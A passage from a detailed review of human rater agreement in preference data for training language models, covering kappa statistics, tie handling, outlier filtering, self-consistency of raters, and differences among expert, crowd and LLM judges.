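| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two summaries | Contract raters | Direction only, indifferent answers dropped | 72–73% | 0.44–0.46* |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two summaries | Researchers | Direction only, indifferent answers dropped | 73% | 0.46* |
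| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking four to nine responses | Contract raters who labelled training data | Split into pairs, ties unspecified | 72.6% | 0.45* |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | As above | Held-out raters, no screening test | As above | 77.3% | 0.55* |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Two chat responses | Crowd workers against researchers | Direction only, weakest preferences dropped | About 63% | 0.26* |
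| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023 | Two chatbots' answers | Mostly graduate students | Ties counted | 63–67% | 0.45–0.51* |
| As above | As above | As above | Ties dropped | 81–82% | 0.62–0.64* |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2, 2024 | Scoring one response | Contract raters | Five points | – | 0.465 at first, 0.791 in the final data |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Two responses | Contract raters | Six points, no tie | – | 0.489 raw, 0.878 in the final data |
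| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 data from 2024 | Difference between two scores | Contract raters | Equal scores count as a tie | – | 0.389 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref data from 2024 | Two responses | Crowd workers and experts | Five points, ties counted | – | 0.268 |
| **2025–2026** | | | | | |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3, 2025 | Two responses | Contract raters | Six points, no tie | – | 0.890 in the final data |
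| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Two responses | Graduate students | "None" counted as an answer | 59% | 0.40 |
| *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 | Scoring one response | Crowd workers | Each rater against the others' average | – | 0.320 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 2026 | Two responses | Five annotators | Ties counted | – | 0.47 |
| As above | As above | As above | Ties dropped | – | 0.68 |
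| Schmidt and colleagues, 2026 | Grading search results | Contractors with a relevant degree | Grades from 0 to 4 | 72.1% on choices derived from the grades | 0.571 on the grades |

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper reports its agreement rates inconsistently. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which the authors matched the contract raters. A table in the appendix gives the same two numbers as the rates at which raters matched each other, and shows authors and raters matching 44% of the time for style and 38% for summaries. The appendix is probably right, because it lists each kind of pairing separately with a margin of error. On either reading, the raters' agreement rates were well below those of the authors, who matched each other 62% and 61% of the time. Random choice among four options would give 25%.

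### Ties, close pairs and longer scales

In the MT-Bench rows, counting ties lowered agreement on the first part of each question from 81% to 63%, even though the same people judged the same answers. Leaving ties out removed the third of paired votes in which at least one person had called a tie. Both people had called a tie in only about a quarter of those pairs.

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were likewise cases where one annotator called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, their average kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if they used the two options equally often. The researchers had excluded one of the six annotators for agreeing less with the rest, so these figures slightly overstate agreement among all six. In both studies, people disagreed more about whether one answer was better than about which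 one was better.

This kind of disagreement persists even when raters can't choose a tie. Nvidia made raters pick a side, hoping they would look harder at small differences. In 22% of the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons, the scores still averaged roughly zero, for example because two raters slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. Those three raters may have seen the pair in almost the same way, but a reward model trained only on which response each rater preferred would receive contradictory labels.

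How analysts break ties between raters can also distort comparisons between groups. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts who judged each MultiPref comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so an analyst who wants one expert label per comparison needs a tie-breaking rule for half the data. Changing only that rule moved the share of comparisons on which experts and crowd workers named opposite winners from 2.5% to 29.8%.

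Raters also agree less when the responses are closer in quality. In OpenAI's summary project, the researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied outputs of the same model, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a Reddit user. This may be why InstructGPT's held-out raters agreed more than the screened ones. The held-out raters produced no training labels, so they probably saw a different mix of responses, perhaps with clearer differences. Bai and colleagues counted only comparisons in which the rater had expressed more than the weakest preference, so their 63% agreement would probably have been lower if they had included the rest.

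MultiPref is a partial exception. Jha sorted its comparisons by the gap in overall quality between the two models, and the expert and crowd labels differed at nearly the same rate, 48–51%, whether the gap was small or large. However, a model's average quality is a rough guide to the quality of any single response.

Older agreement figures look worse than they are because they come from choices among more options. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other 61% of the time when choosing among four summaries, while the researchers in OpenAI's next project agreed 73% of the time when choosing between two. After correction for guessing, the figures are 0.48 and 0.46. The two projects' raters still differ after the same correction, at 0.28 in the first project and about 0.45 in the second. This gap is consistent with the second group's stricter training, though harder comparisons in the first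 project could explain part of it.

Longer scales bring a different problem, because a weighted kappa can give little weight to disagreement about which response is better. All the Nvidia kappas use quadratic weights, so the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. If one rater slightly prefers the first response and another slightly prefers the second, the penalty is at most a ninth of that for a disagreement between the two ends of the scale. But the two raters disagree completely about which response is better, and that is what most training uses.

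### How filtering produced the HelpSteer kappas

Nvidia calculated the highest figures in the table, 0.878 and 0.890, after applying its filter for outlying labels. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues published the value at each stage:

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All preferences as the raters gave them | 0.489 |
| Only the three closest labels per comparison, without the 10% of comparisons where even those were more than two points apart | 0.843 |
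| Also without the 22% of comparisons that averaged to zero | 0.878 |

Agreement rises from the first row to the last because outliers were removed, not because the raters changed their judgements. Wang and colleagues described the increase as evidence that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. It did so here, but it would do so in almost any dataset, because the procedure selects labels for agreeing with each other.

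The filtered figure reveals little about the raters, because the filter would produce high agreement even from random choices. If five people ignored the responses and picked at random from the six options, which run from −3 to +3 without a zero, at least three would land on the same side of zero. Three scores on one side are never more than two points apart, so every comparison would pass the filter. The weighted kappa of the three closest labels would be between 0.82 and 0.89, depending on how the analyst measures the distance between options. HelpSteer3 used the same procedure with three to five raters per comparison, and its kappas range from 0.857 for multilingual questions to 0.897 for code. Nvidia's raters were certainly not choosing at random, but the evidence for this is the raw figure of 0.489.

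Agreement on helpfulness also rose in HelpSteer2, where raters scored single responses. It went from 0.465 to 0.706 after Nvidia and Scale AI made several changes at once. They clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, had at least two people review each annotation, removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, and kept the three closest scores out of as many as five. Removing another 10% of the samples raised agreement to 0.791. By the end, they had excluded about half of all the annotations. Clearer guidelines may have produced some real improvement, but the published figures don't separate it from the effect of filtering.

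Filtering made sense for Nvidia, which wanted a clean training set, because a comparison on which raters split evenly gives a reward model little information about which response is better. The HelpSteer3 paper acknowledges that its high kappa is partly due to the filtering. But a company choosing a vendor should ask for the agreement rate before any labels were removed, which for general chat responses is more likely to be near 0.3–0.5 than 0.9.

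### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues, who studied why raters disagree, counted a comparison as contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, some raters clearly preferred one response and others clearly preferred the other.

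The researchers read 100 contested examples from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new examples from each dataset. An example could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Type | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
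| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
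| Error | False statements and other faults | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model listed factors to consider in 356 words, while another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither answer is wrong, and the prompt doesn't indicate how much the user wants to read.

Other prompts had more than one sensible meaning. For example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot introduced itself as a robust, scalable server. In the other, it displayed the server's command prompt and waited for input. A rater who imagined a user practising database commands would prefer the second response, but one who imagined a playful user might not.

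Refusals divided MultiPref's raters much more than HelpSteer2's, probably because the prompts were different. In one MultiPref example, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One model answered that there were none, and another began to list some. Raters also disagreed when both responses declined but one lectured the user and the other apologised.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples make this plausible, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. They inferred the causes from the examples and didn't ask the raters. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a researcher could find a stylistic reason for a disagreement that came from a careless click. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They studied only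 50 examples per dataset, so the share of MultiPref disagreements attributed to length, reported as 38%, could easily be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

Two raters with the same taste can still disagree if one notices an error that the other misses, as could easily happen with the response about reheated rice.

Some disagreement arises because raters must give a single judgement on several qualities. Ziegler and colleagues found that a rater might have a clear view of whether each summary was accurate, grammatical or complete, but the summaries often had different faults, so the rater had to decide which fault mattered most. The researchers found this hard to do consistently even though they had designed the task, and suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems instead. Two raters may then agree that two problems exist even if they disagree about which is worse.

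*Safe RLHF* (2023) tested the simpler remedy of asking about helpfulness and safety separately. Crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when a single judgement had to cover both. A response that gives full instructions for something dangerous may be more helpful but less safe than the alternative, so a combined question leaves each rater to decide how much weight to give each quality.

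Narrower questions don't always produce high agreement, however. HelpSteer2's raters at first had a kappa of 0.169 for coherence, compared with 0.465 for helpfulness. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4 in the final data, so raters had little real variation to agree about.

### Does comparing responses produce more agreement than scoring them?

Developers often justify pairwise comparison by saying that people find it easier to do consistently than scoring responses one at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same 33 students do both tasks, using 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's published data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The students scored individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response in each pair and marked how much better it was. Two students judged each item,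 after an hour's training that deliberately left the meaning of "quality" open.

| Measure of agreement | Scoring one response | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, using the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa, direction of preference only | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one student had none | 86% | 81% |

The lower three figures for single scores come from subtracting one response's score from the other's. Neither method consistently gives higher agreement, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable. Students are not contract raters, but Nvidia's raters give a similar result. Their initial kappa was 0.465 for scoring helpfulness and 0.489 for comparing the same kind of responses. But they scored both responses just before comparing them, so the two judgements weren't independent.

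Comparing responses has other advantages over scoring them. When two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so a comparison can record a difference that a five-point score misses. Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10 but gave them up. Two good raters might rank texts identically while one used higher numbers than the other, and scores drifted as the model improved and raters got used to better text. Raters who gave almost everything a 7 or an 8 could also pass the quality checks. Comparison also did better in Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers, but that study tested correctness, not agreement.

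Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the items on which students differed widely in one task overlapped only slightly with those in the other, and the correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was 0.2. This is only weak evidence against Zhang and colleagues' account, which implies that a prompt with two meanings should divide people whichever task they are doing. With only two judgements per item, chance largely decides which items look contested, so one would expect a low correlation even if some prompts really are more divisive than others.

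### Do researchers' own disagreements set a limit?

On one type of summary comparison, OpenAI's raters agreed with individual researchers 77% of the time, give or take two points, while the researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take four. The difference could be chance, but raters can exceed the researchers' figure if they are more careful. Careless choices by either of two researchers lower their agreement, so a more careful rater can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

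Disagreement among the researchers limits how often any rater can agree with them. Even an ideal rater, who always picks the summary that most researchers would pick, must disagree with some of them whenever they are divided. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on all the others, the ideal rater would match a randomly chosen researcher 73% of the time. If instead about one researcher in six dissented on every comparison, the figure would be 84%. The limit must lie between these two values, so OpenAI's raters were at most about seven points below it, and hiring better ones could not have raised this measure by much.

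The earlier project had far more room for improvement. According to their appendix, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on 61% of summary choices but with the raters on only 38%. The raters agreed with each other on 46%, which hints that they shared a standard the researchers did not. That standard could have been a preference for copied sentences, but the margins of error are wide enough that the gap between 38% and 46% could be due to chance.

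Discussion can raise the limit on agreement. When OpenAI's researchers discussed a comparison with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. In the MT-Bench study, people whose choice differed from GPT-4's were shown its judgement. They considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, so many first choices are evidently not firm. Some people may have been willing to change because they noticed something they had missed, and others because they deferred to a confident argument, but the agreement rate would rise in either case.

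Whether researchers should be the benchmark depends on what a company wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between using raters to extend the designers' judgement and using them as a source of independent evidence. OpenAI's summary project used raters in the first way. Anthropic's early project was closer to the second, since it left crowd workers to apply their own standards. A 63% match with researchers is a defect in the first kind of project, but in the second it may partly mean that the crowd workers wanted something different from a chatbot.

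In that second kind of project, the limit depends on how much people's wishes differ. A company could get raters to agree about the two necklace answers by telling them that shorter is better, but the labels would then record the company's preference about length instead of what the raters preferred.

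## Does the same rater give the same judgement twice?

How often raters agree with each other sets a lower limit on how consistent they are, but it can't show whether they disagree because their standards differ or because their own judgements vary. If two raters judge independently, they can't agree with each other more often than they would agree with their own earlier answers, on average. Two raters who agree 73% of the time would therefore repeat at least 73% of their own choices on average.

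To find out how far above that limit raters are, researchers have to show people the same comparison again, and most preference datasets contain no such repeats. A second answer from the same person costs as much as a label for a new comparison. The shared questions in OpenAI's summary project and the multiple raters in HelpSteer3 only allow comparisons between different people. The repeat also needs to come after a long enough gap, because a rater who sees a pair again after five minutes may remember the first answer.

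### Repeating a choice days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the most direct recent test, though it is small. In the study, 87 people recruited through Prolific compared chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 (68%). Their preference did not necessarily reverse in the other 24, because they could also choose "about the same".

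Participants repeated their choice 68% of the time overall, which is low for people judging answers to their own questions. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers kept only the "much better" labels for their model, 291 of 673 preferences. With so few repeats, the gap between 74% and 59% could be chance, and the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 77%.

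Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected many more repeats, but on a moral question. Participants read five facts about each of two patients and chose which one should receive a kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, mixed in with other pairs, with the patients' positions swapped at random. On the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs they did so 86–88% of the time, so any two answers from one person would match roughly 80% of the time.

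Participants were less consistent on cases they found difficult and on those they took longer to answer. They had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and went back less than 2% of the time, so stray clicks explain little of the inconsistency.

Both studies are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater's choices vary at random, and vary more when the two responses are closely matched. For example, a rater with an 80% chance of picking response A each time would make the same choice twice 68% of the time.

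### Searching old data for repeats

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the stronger claim that many ratings reflect no preference at all. They looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the responses with a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

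Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts by using software to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, in which no prompt appears twice. They counted a similar pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for it differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it was about one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores.

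| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median participant's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The median PRISM participant's inconsistency rate is almost three times the rate for all pairs. This can happen when a few people supply many consistent pairs. For example, if one person has 9 inconsistent pairs out of 90 and two others each have one out of two, the median rate is 50% but the rate for all pairs is 12%.

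However, the 56.4% and 19.9% figures probably describe different sets of pairs. An appendix to the paper lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same 0.9 cut-off, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. PRISM showed participants up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which gives between 42,000 and 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the larger set consists mainly of these, a participant who gave a good answer 80 and a poor one 40 would count as inconsistent. The 56.4% is therefore weak evidence that typical participants contradict themselves more than half the time. Even the 19.9% is probably too high, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses.

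The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In another pair, they thought a prompt about the personal details a school keeps on pupils should be rated more harmful than one about how it records and shares grades. Their breakdown implies that in over 100 of the 240 results counted as inconsistent, the ratings differed in the direction they expected.

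The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Participants' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request might sound slightly less reckless, but not enough to justify a 100-point difference.

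### No opinion, or one made on the spot

In the paper's most striking example, a PRISM participant gave identical exchanges scores of 10, 50 and 100. In each, the user wrote "Hello", and the chatbot returned the greeting and offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues explain such cases with survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers months later. This suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option greatly changes survey results.

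Other research suggests that people often form a preference only when asked for it, based on whatever comes to mind. They choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also pick one option in a direct choice but score the other higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues used these ideas to sort 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt.

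| Category | What the score reflects | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion, only the need to answer | The greeting: 10, 50, 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the task, or a misreading of it | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 | 4 (9%) |
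| Genuine preference | A real opinion, though it may be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63, 85 | 1 (2%) |

They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, repair the task where it causes artefacts, and train on genuine preferences. Consistency alone does not make a preference genuine in the sense the developer wants. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass a repeat test even though they are answering different questions.

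In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold a choice they have just made. Fifty Prolific participants picked the better of two responses and then explained why. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer with Venus, the "morning star", but after the swap praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

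A rater who fails to notice a swap has not necessarily changed their mind. The page showed a single response with no A or B label, so noticing the swap depended partly on remembering unfamiliar text. No rater made the original choice again, so the experiment did not test whether they would repeat it. The experiment is more relevant to the written explanations that projects such as HelpSteer3 collect, because a rater can give a fluent reason for a choice without having had that reason in mind when choosing.

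### What the 44 cases can support

Ghafouri and colleagues selected their 44 cases for having scores at least 15 points apart. The 57% is therefore the share of non-attitudes among contradictory scores, and doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Kirk and colleagues had earlier looked for PRISM participants who scored identical responses to the same prompt, whether or not the scores differed. They also happened to find 44 cases, with a median difference of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. But in nearly all of these, two models gave the same answer at the same time, so participants could see the duplicates together. These cases show that people use the slider fairly steadily within one sitting.

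Some of the contradictory scores may also come from a single sitting, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM raters see two responses from the same model. These can be identical, so a rater could give the same text two different scores in one turn. Several of the published examples clearly come from mid-conversation. Four of the nine also include a score of exactly 50, which could mean the rater didn't move the slider, if it started at the midpoint. Where the same exchange did recur later, the preceding conversation may have changed how suitable the reply was.

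The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which opinions are plausible. They could not think of a reason to prefer one ordinary greeting to another, so they classified all 18 cases of generic content as non-attitudes. They present this pattern as support for their categories, but it largely follows from how they sorted the cases. They acknowledge that they were interpreting scores and could not observe what participants were thinking.

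### Dropping inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent PluriHarms participants reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they divided the variation in a person's scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in that person's scores for random sets of prompts. Because this analysis didn't use repeated or equivalent prompts, someone who gave 5 to a mild question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one would look inconsistent, even if they would repeat both scores exactly.

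The more consistent half of participants gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more lenient. But if someone considers nearly everything on a theme harmful, their scores within that theme will also vary less, so the consistency measure may partly reflect strictness.

The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the details. The researchers repeatedly drew five participants at random and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all participants, draws from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and draws from the less consistent half reversed 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine the two. Dropping only the less consistent half would then have changed about 11% of verdicts. Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts, for which a small shift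 in scores can reverse a majority. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether dropping inconsistent participants improves a reward model remains untested.

Participants' age, education, income, politics, experience of online abuse and psychological measures barely predicted their inconsistency. About half of the remaining variation was between themes and only about a tenth was between people. A company therefore couldn't use a background questionnaire to screen out raters who are inconsistent in this sense, and changing the themes might make more difference than changing the raters.

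### Inattention and better noise models

A simpler explanation for changed answers is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. This is only partly convincing, because attention checks catch people who aren't reading at all, and someone who reads carefully about nuclear reactors may still click through a dull greeting. The kidney study is better evidence, because Boerstler and colleagues removed every session with a failed attention check, and people still changed their answers on hard cases.

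Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the noise, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. But they worry that a noise model would treat a score with no opinion behind it as just a weaker preference. They add that a bias towards leniency would not average out as random noise does. The distinction between a weak preference and no preference is sound, but a developer who sees one changed answer cannot tell which of the two lay behind it. The evidence for leniency depends on the theme measure, which has the problems described above.

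### From research participants to contract raters

The participants in these five studies came from Prolific, and none was a contract rater labelling data for an AI company. PRISM's participants had no guidelines on what makes a response good. Contract raters usually have a written standard, so one with no personal opinion about greetings can still apply a rule about them. Training could make contract raters more consistent than these participants, and tight time limits could make them less consistent. Either effect might change over weeks on a project.

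Companies could cheaply measure how consistent their raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individuals well. A rater who makes the same choice 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeated items. Together, the 500 repeats would give the project's average consistency to within about four percentage points.

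## Do expert raters judge more reliably than crowd workers?

Many companies try to get better labels by hiring raters with a qualification in the subject, who can cost several times as much as crowd workers. Experts could be worth the extra money if they agree with each other more often, are right more often, or apply a different standard that the company prefers. One of these advantages doesn't guarantee the others. Any food microbiologist would notice the error about reheated rice, so hiring microbiologists to judge that answer should raise both accuracy and agreement. But if a chatbot comforts a user after a quarrel, two counsellors may agree that its reply takes the user's side too readily, while crowd workers like the reply. The counsellors are applying a different standard, and it is debatable whether that standard is more correct.

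The best-supported difference is that experts judge emotional support by a different standard from crowd workers. Experts also agree with each other more than crowd workers do on some of those judgements, but apparently not when they compare everyday chatbot answers. There is much less evidence on whether experts are right more often than crowd workers.

### What MultiPref counts as an expert

A fair comparison needs experts and crowd workers to judge the same responses, because people agree less when responses are close in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that this is true of experts too.

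MultiPref meets this condition, because two crowd workers and two experts (people with a relevant graduate degree) judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. The responses came from six models answering 5,323 prompts. According to *ResponseRank*, raters also compared the responses separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

Zhang and colleagues report that both groups came from Prolific, a general research site, so the experts had the right degree but did not necessarily work in the field. A degree is also little help in judging responses to many of the prompts. For example, a physics degree helps a rater compare two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, but not two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

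### Two experts disagree as often as two crowd workers

Jha reduced each judgement to one of three labels: response A, response B or a tie. The experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, compared with about 67% if they had picked labels at random, so they were not guessing. Jha does not publish the crowd workers' disagreement rate, but the paper's other results imply that it is about 48.9%. The experts therefore disagreed slightly more often than the crowd workers, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

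The calculation relies on Jha's test of rules for combining the two labels in each group. Suppose one expert picks A, while the other expert and both crowd workers pick B. If any vote for A makes the group's label A, the experts' label is A and the crowd workers' label is B, although three of the four people preferred B. If a split counts as a tie, the experts' label is a tie and the two groups don't have opposite labels.

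| How two raters' labels become one | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vote for A wins, otherwise any vote for B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Any vote for A wins, otherwise any tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Any vote for B wins, otherwise any tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Every split counts as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
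| No rule: only comparisons where both pairs were unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

The crowd workers' disagreement rate can be worked out in three steps:

1. If any vote for A wins, and otherwise any vote for B, a pair's label is a tie only when both people called a tie. The labels differed without naming opposite winners in 15.1% of comparisons (44.9% minus 29.8%), so in those cases exactly one pair had unanimously called a tie. The other pair had unanimously picked a winner in 4.0% of all comparisons and was split in 11.1%.
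2. If every split counts as a tie, the groups' labels match in 58.8% of comparisons. In 21.1% both pairs were unanimous and chose the same label. In 11.1% one pair had called a tie and the other was split. In the remaining 26.6%, both pairs must have been split.
3. Both pairs were unanimous in 27.6% of comparisons, which leaves 45.8% in which only one pair was split. The experts were split in 50.1% overall, so they were the only split pair in 23.5%, and the crowd workers were the only split pair in 22.3%. Adding the 26.6% in which both were split gives 48.9% for the crowd workers.

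Requiring a graduate degree did not make labels more consistent on ordinary chatbot questions. This may not hold for professional work, where a degree would matter more.

### Opposite winners don't prove different standards

In the main analysis, Jha avoids tie-breaking by using only the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' in 23.6% of these. In 9.2% the groups chose opposite winners, and in the other 14.4% one group called a tie. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because comparisons on which people agree tend to be easier than the rest.

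The effect of expertise could be smaller than this figure, however, because two pairs of crowd workers would also contradict each other sometimes. If all four raters had an 80% chance of picking response A, whatever their qualifications, the two pairs would name opposite winners in 11% of the cases where both were unanimous. To isolate the effect of expertise, a researcher would need to know how often two pairs from the same group name opposite winners, but MultiPref has only one pair from each group per comparison.

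Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, offers a rough substitute. Its authors and the experts they recruited judged some of the same answers, and in 246 cases each group was unanimous. The two groups' labels differed in 30.5% of these cases and named opposite winners in 8.5%. Both groups could claim expertise, yet they contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did. The prompts and models were different, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that the experts' graduate degrees explain little of MultiPref's 9.2%.

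### Why a short ranking stayed the same

Companies also use preference labels to rank models by how often each one wins. Jha got the same ranking of MultiPref's six models from the experts' labels as from the crowd workers'. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Many of the individual differences cancelled out, because a model that lost one comparison in the switch often won another.

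The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. By Jha's estimate, the two models that were 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places, so the unchanged ranking was partly luck. A longer ranking would probably change, because fitting more models into the same range makes the gaps smaller. With ten evenly spaced models, 2.2 points apart, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would move. With twenty models, at least one change in the ranking is almost certain.

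These probabilities are less precise than they look. Jha checks the method on six models, and both the method and resampling of the real data give a 28% chance of any change. But the method assumes that the six models are evenly spaced, about four points apart, and the real ones were not. If one pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change would have been at least 38%, not 28%. The general point still holds, because real leaderboards often contain dozens of models with very similar scores.

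Some of the change in win rates would occur even if a company replaced one group of crowd workers with another. If the six models appeared equally often, sampling error alone would shift their win rates by about one point, and the measured shifts were typically about 1.9 points. Experts and crowd workers probably differ a little in what they prefer, but this difference is much smaller than the disagreement within each group.

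### LLM judges match crowd workers slightly more often

Jha also asked which group LLM judges resemble. Three models with downloadable weights, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judged 2,500 sampled comparisons, seeing each pair of responses in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Matched the experts' label | Matched the crowd workers' label | Reversed its choice when the order changed |
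|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more often with the crowd workers. When Jha included comparisons where the order of the responses affected the verdict, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it could have been due to chance. The gap may exist because companies train such models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without knowing what data the models were trained on.

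The result matters in practice because a company can make its LLM judge look better by checking it against crowd workers instead of experts. It is not evidence that crowd workers are right more often. Technical details can matter far more than the choice of raters, though. When Jha changed only the format in which one LLM judge had to answer, the judge repeated its earlier verdict on just 47.2% of 500 comparisons.

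### Experts on empathy and the people who need it

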